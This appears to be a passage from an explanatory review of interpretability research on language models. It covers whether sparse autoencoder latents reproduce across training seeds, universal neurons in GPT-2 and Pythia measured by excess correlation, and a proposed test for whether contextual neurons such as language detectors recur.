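Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom give another reason to consider latents together. They counted how often latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B were active on the same token, and found groups that were active together more often than chance would predict. One group in Gemma responded to "of" after an expression of quantity. A central latent was active in every case, and others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". For "many of", the "some of" latent was stronger than the "all of" latent, while for "almost all of", the "all of" latent was stronger. If a neuron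 had terms for all of these latents, treating each as a separate meaning would miss that they jointly represent a quantity.

This objection is weaker for larger dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues found that the groups became smaller and less common as dictionaries grew, and that most latents could still be interpreted individually. But larger dictionaries also have the most splitting.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

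If a dictionary has found a neuron's true components, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. The language model stayed fixed, so this tests whether the dictionary is reproducible, not whether a retrained model would have the same neurons.

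"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximize their average cosine similarity. It counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP layer in Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Even among Pythia dictionaries trained from nine seeds, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one dictionary.

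At least some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, where they report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language model activations. But this is an average similarity, not a share of latents. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. So the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

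Song and colleagues also give conditions under which a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Every token must use at most k latents, the reconstruction must be perfect, no two combinations of at most k latents may produce the same activations, and the data must cover enough of these combinations. In a small artificial example built to fit these conditions, TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on real language models don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

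On real activations, standard autoencoders have been more stable across training runs than TopK autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With a standard autoencoder, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, but it explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found standard autoencoders more stable.

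Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time, so they were not just noise. For example, one run might divide a two-dimensional region along one pair of axes and another run along a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

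If this usually happens, a neuron's total for a group of related latents should be more reliable than any single term. One run might divide French into legal and conversational text, and another into formal writing and everything else. The individual terms would differ, but the neuron's total for French could be almost the same in both.

Repeated training also helps check descriptions that only sound convincing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, automatic descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

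### When a dictionary is evidence about one neuron

Many dictionaries have no row for an MLP neuron. Those of Paulo and Belrose describe the MLP layer's output, which already sums the contributions of all the neurons, and those of Gerasimov and colleagues describe the residual stream. Such a dictionary could contain a clean French latent whether the model had one French neuron or spread French over a thousand mixed ones. Studying a single neuron requires a dictionary that describes the neurons' activations, as in the work of Bricken and colleagues and of Shafran and colleagues.

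Even good latents don't show how the model uses a single neuron. Turning off the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, but it also changed the activations of many neurons at once, so the result is evidence about the layer rather than any one neuron. To test one neuron, we could subtract only the Korean term from its activation, leave the other neurons unchanged, and measure the loss on Korean text. We could then subtract only its HTTP term and measure the loss on HTTP requests. If only the first subtraction raised the loss, the neuron's response to HTTP requests might be an accident that the model doesn't use.

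A dictionary would give fairly strong evidence that a neuron is mixed if the neuron's row predicted its activation well on new text and most of that prediction came from two groups of latents with nothing obvious in common. The same two groups should also appear with other seeds and dictionary sizes. If the row is inaccurate or the groups change with every run, the dictionary may still describe the layer well, but we can't use it to determine what this neuron encodes.

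Evidence that a neuron is monosemantic is harder to get, because a single dominant term could come from a dictionary too small to separate two contexts. To examine the leftover error, we could collect the tokens on which the neuron is much more active than its row predicts and read the surrounding text. If a supposed French neuron's largest errors were scattered over all kinds of text, that would be some evidence that it is monosemantic. If most of them came from HTTP requests, the neuron would probably have a second context for which the dictionary has no latent.

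## Do the same contextual neurons recur in models trained on the same data?

If a neuron mixes Korean text and HTTP requests, the pairing may come from something in the data, or it may be chance. One way to find out is to train the same model again from a different seed and look for the neuron in the new copy. Neurons are most likely to recur in this test because the architecture and training data stay the same. If a French neuron disappears when only the seed changes, we have little reason to expect it in a model with a different design, though finding it again wouldn't show that other designs have it too.

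To find a neuron's counterpart in a model trained from another seed, researchers run both models on the same text and look for neurons that activate on the same tokens. A neuron with such a counterpart in models trained from other seeds is called a universal neuron. Researchers can't match neurons by number because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so neuron 669 in one model need not correspond to neuron 669 in another.

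A feature can recur even when no single neuron does. One copy of a model might have a dedicated French neuron, while another spreads the same information across fifty mixed neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) call it representational universality when the information recurs and implementation universality when the individual components do. Their study, the largest to compare neurons across seeds, measures implementation universality.

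### Measuring recurrence with excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from its own seed, and repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the test portion of The Pile. For each neuron i in the first copy, they calculated the correlation with every neuron j in each of the other four:

ρ(i, j) = average of (vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ)

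Here vᵢ is the neuron's activation on a token, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept only running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, which are enough to calculate the correlations.

The neuron's best match in another copy is the neuron with the highest correlation. But GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, and with that many candidates the best match can look fairly good even if nothing really corresponds. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures of neurons. The excess correlation is the difference, averaged over the other four copies m:

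ϱᵢ = average over m of [max ρ(i, neurons of m) − max ρ(i, rotated neurons of m)]

If a neuron's best matches have correlations of 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.85, and its best rotated match always has a correlation of 0.25, then its excess correlation is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

The baseline may make the test harder for some contextual neurons to pass. If hundreds of neurons in a layer carry some information about whether a text is French, a random mixture of them will carry some too. A French neuron would then have a high baseline and a low excess correlation, even if it had a near-perfect counterpart in every copy.

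### About one neuron in eighty recurs in GPT-2 medium

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while noting that no threshold is principled.

| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The figure for GPT-2 medium comes from the count, 1,253 of 98,304. The paper's text gives it as 1.23%.

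One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer for GPT-2 small's high share of universal neurons is that these neurons become less common as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share. The two models also differ in their training data, in how they represent position and in whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

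A neuron that recurs in one copy of the model usually has a reasonable counterpart in the copies trained from other seeds too. For universal neurons, the best match in the most similar copy and the best match in the least similar copy differed by an average of 0.105. The counterparts also tend to be at a similar depth.

The preprint presented the low shares as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. The journal version omits this and says only that 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold. The more cautious wording seems right because the share depends heavily on the threshold.

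### The contextual neurons among them

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β) · variance on "no" tokens + β · variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

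Here β is the share of "yes" tokens. The result is 1 if the label completely determines the activation and 0 if it explains nothing.

The most common universal neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the position in the text or a grammatical property such as negation. But many respond to topics or contexts. One activates only in medical text, such as abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Three respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America respectively. An appendix shows 30 more contextual neurons that activate on text from particular sources within The Pile, and many of them always activate on non-English text.

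The regional neurons may be only partly contextual, because a token like "Toronto" suggests Canada even without the surrounding text. The medical neuron is a clearer case, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report comparing its activation on the same token inside and outside medical text.

These examples show that at least some contextual neurons recur, but not what share of them do, because the study started with universal neurons and then checked which were contextual. Measuring the share would require starting with all the contextual neurons in one copy of the model and counting how many recur. For example, 30 recurring neurons would be half of the contextual neurons if GPT-2 medium had 60, but 1% if it had 3,000. Even the number of recurring contextual neurons is unknown, because contexts are hard to label automatically. Gurnee and colleagues used The Pile's source labels and topics from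 a simple statistical model, and they say this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

### Does recurring suggest a single feature?

Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. They argued, in part, that important features tend to get dedicated neurons, and that the same features should be important in models trained on the same data. They also argued that a mixed neuron is unlikely to have a counterpart in another model, because that model would have to combine the same unrelated features in one neuron.

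We can illustrate the second argument with invented numbers. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, and each encodes one feature drawn at random from 1,000. A given neuron then has about a 95% chance of sharing its feature with a neuron in the same layer of another copy. If each neuron instead encodes two features, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the chance that another neuron encodes the same pair falls to about 0.6%.

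This assumes that any feature is equally likely to be paired with any other, which is doubtful for contexts. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because they rarely occur together. If training favours certain pairings, the same mixture could recur in every model. The recurring neurons for non-English text could be an example. GPT-2's training data is mostly English, so "not in English" may be a single useful feature for the model, but a neuron shared by several languages would activate on much the same text.

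The statistics of universal neurons also fit the idea that they are monosemantic. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as we would expect from a neuron that responds to one specific feature, while those of other neurons have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. This isn't proof, because a neuron that is rarely active can still be mixed.

### What the correlation can miss

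Common inputs dominate a correlation, so two neurons can match almost perfectly and still differ in a rare context. Suppose French makes up 1% of tokens, and Korean and HTTP requests make up 0.01% each. A neuron in one model is on only for French and Korean, and a neuron in another is on only for French and HTTP requests. Each is on for 1.01% of tokens, and both are on for 1%, which gives a correlation of 0.99. We would call the French neuron universal and miss that its second feature differs between the models. If Korean and HTTP requests were each as common as French, the correlation would be only 0.49.

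Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same copy of a model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. They suggest that the duplicates may agree only on common features and each be polysemantic with different rare ones, or that each may make a slightly noisy estimate of the same feature, which the model improves by combining them. Very few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues see as support for both explanations. If the first explanation holds for contextual neurons, even one that recurs in every copy could also encode rare features.

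Two copies can also represent the same feature when the correlation between their neurons is low. Suppose the French neuron in one copy corresponds to four neurons in another, each active on a different quarter of the French text. Its correlation with each of the four is about 0.5, so it would fail the test after the baseline is subtracted, but it would match their sum perfectly. If the second copy instead represents French with many mixed neurons, no small group of them will match the French neuron well.

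### When universal neurons appear in training

The results so far concern finished models. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same measure to five copies of GPT-2 small at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. These are the shares of neurons above three thresholds:

| Excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
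|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% |
| Above 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% |
| Above 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons were present at the first checkpoint, and most of the later increase happened by the second. The final share of 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because Nandan and colleagues compared the first copy with each of the others separately and averaged the shares. A neuron can therefore count towards the 5.71% even if it has a good match in only one other copy.

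More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was over 90% in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable. Universal neurons made up 4.74% of neurons at the first checkpoint and 5.56% at the second. If 80% of the first group persisted, they would account for 3.79 of the 5.56 percentage points, so nearly a third of the universal neurons at the second checkpoint would be new.

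Persistence here means only that a neuron still has a counterpart. The counterpart could be a different neuron than before, and both neurons could have changed what they respond to. The first checkpoint is also too late to show how universal neurons form, or how many contextual neurons appear and vanish early in training, as most of the German-detecting neurons in Pythia 70M did.

Nandan and colleagues then set groups of neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Removing the non-universal neurons had little effect. The paper describes this comparison as removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, but a model is unlikely to predict almost as well after losing nearly all its MLP neurons. The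 control group may have been smaller than described, so the result is weak evidence about how important universal neurons are compared with others.

It is also not evidence about contextual neurons, because Nandan and colleagues didn't sort the neurons by what they respond to. In GPT-2 medium, the universal neurons for single words are concentrated in the first two layers, so the large effect in the first layer may come mostly from neurons that respond to single words.

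### Features that recur without a matching neuron

The best evidence that a context can recur without its own neuron comes from Bricken and colleagues. They trained two copies of their one-layer model from different seeds and a separate dictionary on each, then matched latents between the copies by the correlation of their activations on about 41 million tokens. All four of the contexts they studied closely had a counterpart:

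| Context | Correlation with the best-matching latent in the other copy |
|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 |

None of these contexts had a neuron of its own in the first copy. Someone matching neurons between the copies could easily have concluded that neither copy represents Arabic consistently.

Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, since each had up to 4,096 candidates to match with and each neuron had only 512. There was also no rotated baseline, so the 0.46 can't be compared with the excess correlations in GPT-2. When a latent has no good match, the second model may lack the feature, or the two dictionaries may have divided it differently. Different division is a serious possibility,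 because Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between dictionaries trained on the same model.

Matching latents can also have different effects on the output. The two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in how much they directly raise or lower each token's logit. Bricken and colleagues think most of this disagreement is noise on tokens that were unlikely anyway. To check, they multiplied each latent's activation by its effect on the token that came next. Latents with similar activations were usually similar on this measure too, which suggests they help predict the same tokens.

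A feature can recur across models even when a neuron dedicated to it does not, as with base64. Bricken and colleagues mention earlier one-layer models, with an activation function designed to make neurons less mixed, in which a single neuron responded to base64. The newer models also have a base64 feature, but even the neuron closest to its latent is mixed.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports a related result for nine seeds of Pythia 70M. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed's residual stream reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the autoencoder did nearly as well as on its original seed. We would expect this if the models hold similar information along different axes. We can't explain missing neurons in the same way, because MLP neurons form a privileged basis.

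The study is by a single independent researcher. McCann found that the latents' output directions in the two copies had an average cosine similarity of over 0.9 even without the rotation. This is puzzling because a random rotation of the residual stream should have moved those directions as well.

### Different model families and more seeds

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* makes a harder comparison, pairing models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), up to about 30 billion parameters. It counts two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron on about 10 million tokens. The number of matches grew with the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match would fall by about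 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number of matches didn't grow systematically with size.

This supports Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the universal share shrinks in larger models, although the comparison is between model families rather than models trained from different random seeds. The matching neurons also became more selective and more specialised in areas such as code and mathematics. This makes it more plausible that neurons like the Go neuron recur across models, but a neuron can specialise in code by responding to brackets rather than context. The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so some matched neurons may be only weakly correlated.

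*PolyPythias* (2025) is the best material for testing whether contextual neurons recur across seeds. It adds 45 training runs to Pythia, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares these seeds' predictions on 4,662 tokens. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows nine seeds of the smallest model through 154 checkpoints to see whether attention heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar times and places. *PolyPythias* reports that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. None of these results show whether the German neuron in Pythia 70M also appears in that model's other nine seeds.

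### A test for contextual neurons

Pythia 70M would be a good place to start. It has only 12,288 neurons, so comparing every neuron in one copy with every neuron in another takes about 151 million correlations. It also contains the German neuron and the language neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found with sparse probing. The Go neuron is in the 1-billion-parameter model, for which *PolyPythias* has no extra seeds.

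We should choose all the contextual neurons in one copy, including the mixed ones, before looking at the other copies. A neuron would qualify if its activation on the same token differs reliably between contexts. We could then calculate what fraction of contextual neurons recur. The GPT-2 study lacks the total needed to calculate this. We should also test a random sample of other neurons from the same layers to see whether contextual neurons recur more often.

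The texts should include equal amounts of many contexts, as in the stricter test of the French neuron. Suppose there are 20 contexts, including French, Korean and HTTP requests. The two neurons from the earlier example, which share French but differ in their second context, would have a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.99.

Next, we should remove the part of each activation that depends only on the current token. For each token, we could subtract the neuron's average activation across the contexts where the token occurs. If a neuron averages 1 on "return" overall and 3 in Go code, its adjusted average on "return" in Go is 2. Two neurons that merely detect the same words would no longer match. This works only for tokens that occur in several contexts, so the comparison should leave out other tokens.

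If a neuron has no good single match, we should try to predict its activation from small groups of neurons in the other copy, starting with two and increasing the number. We should choose the groups on one set of texts and test them on another. The results could then fall into four patterns:

| Best single match | Small group | Rare contexts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Not needed | Agree | The neuron recurs |
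| Good | Not needed | Differ | The main context recurs, but the neuron is mixed in at least one copy |
| Poor | Good | Agree | Several neurons in the other copy share the neuron's role |
| Poor | Poor | Unclear | The feature is spread widely or missing |

A probe on the whole layer could help interpret the last pattern. If the probe easily detects the context in the other copy, the layer contains that information even though no small group of neurons carries it.

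Neurons with matching activations may still affect their models differently. To test this, we could mean-ablate both neurons in each matched pair, as Quirke and colleagues did with the German neuron, and compare how much the loss rises within the context. If the German neuron's counterparts activated on German text but ablating them had almost no effect, the German detector would have recurred without the same influence on the model's predictions.

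Ten seeds would be enough to estimate how reliably an individual neuron recurs. If a neuron had a counterpart in all nine other copies, we could be 95% confident that it would recur in at least about 72% of further copies. If it had a counterpart in all four other copies, the most possible in the GPT-2 study, that lower bound would be only 47%.

For mixed neurons, we should check whether the whole mixture recurs. If one copy had a neuron for Korean and citations, another had one for Korean and recipes, and a third had one for citations and Go code, the pairings would look accidental. If Korean and citations appeared together in all ten copies, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The two contexts might share a property that we haven't noticed, or training might favour combining them because they rarely occur in the same text. To distinguish these explanations, we could write new texts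 that have the suspected shared property but are neither Korean nor citations, and check whether they activate the neuron in every copy.
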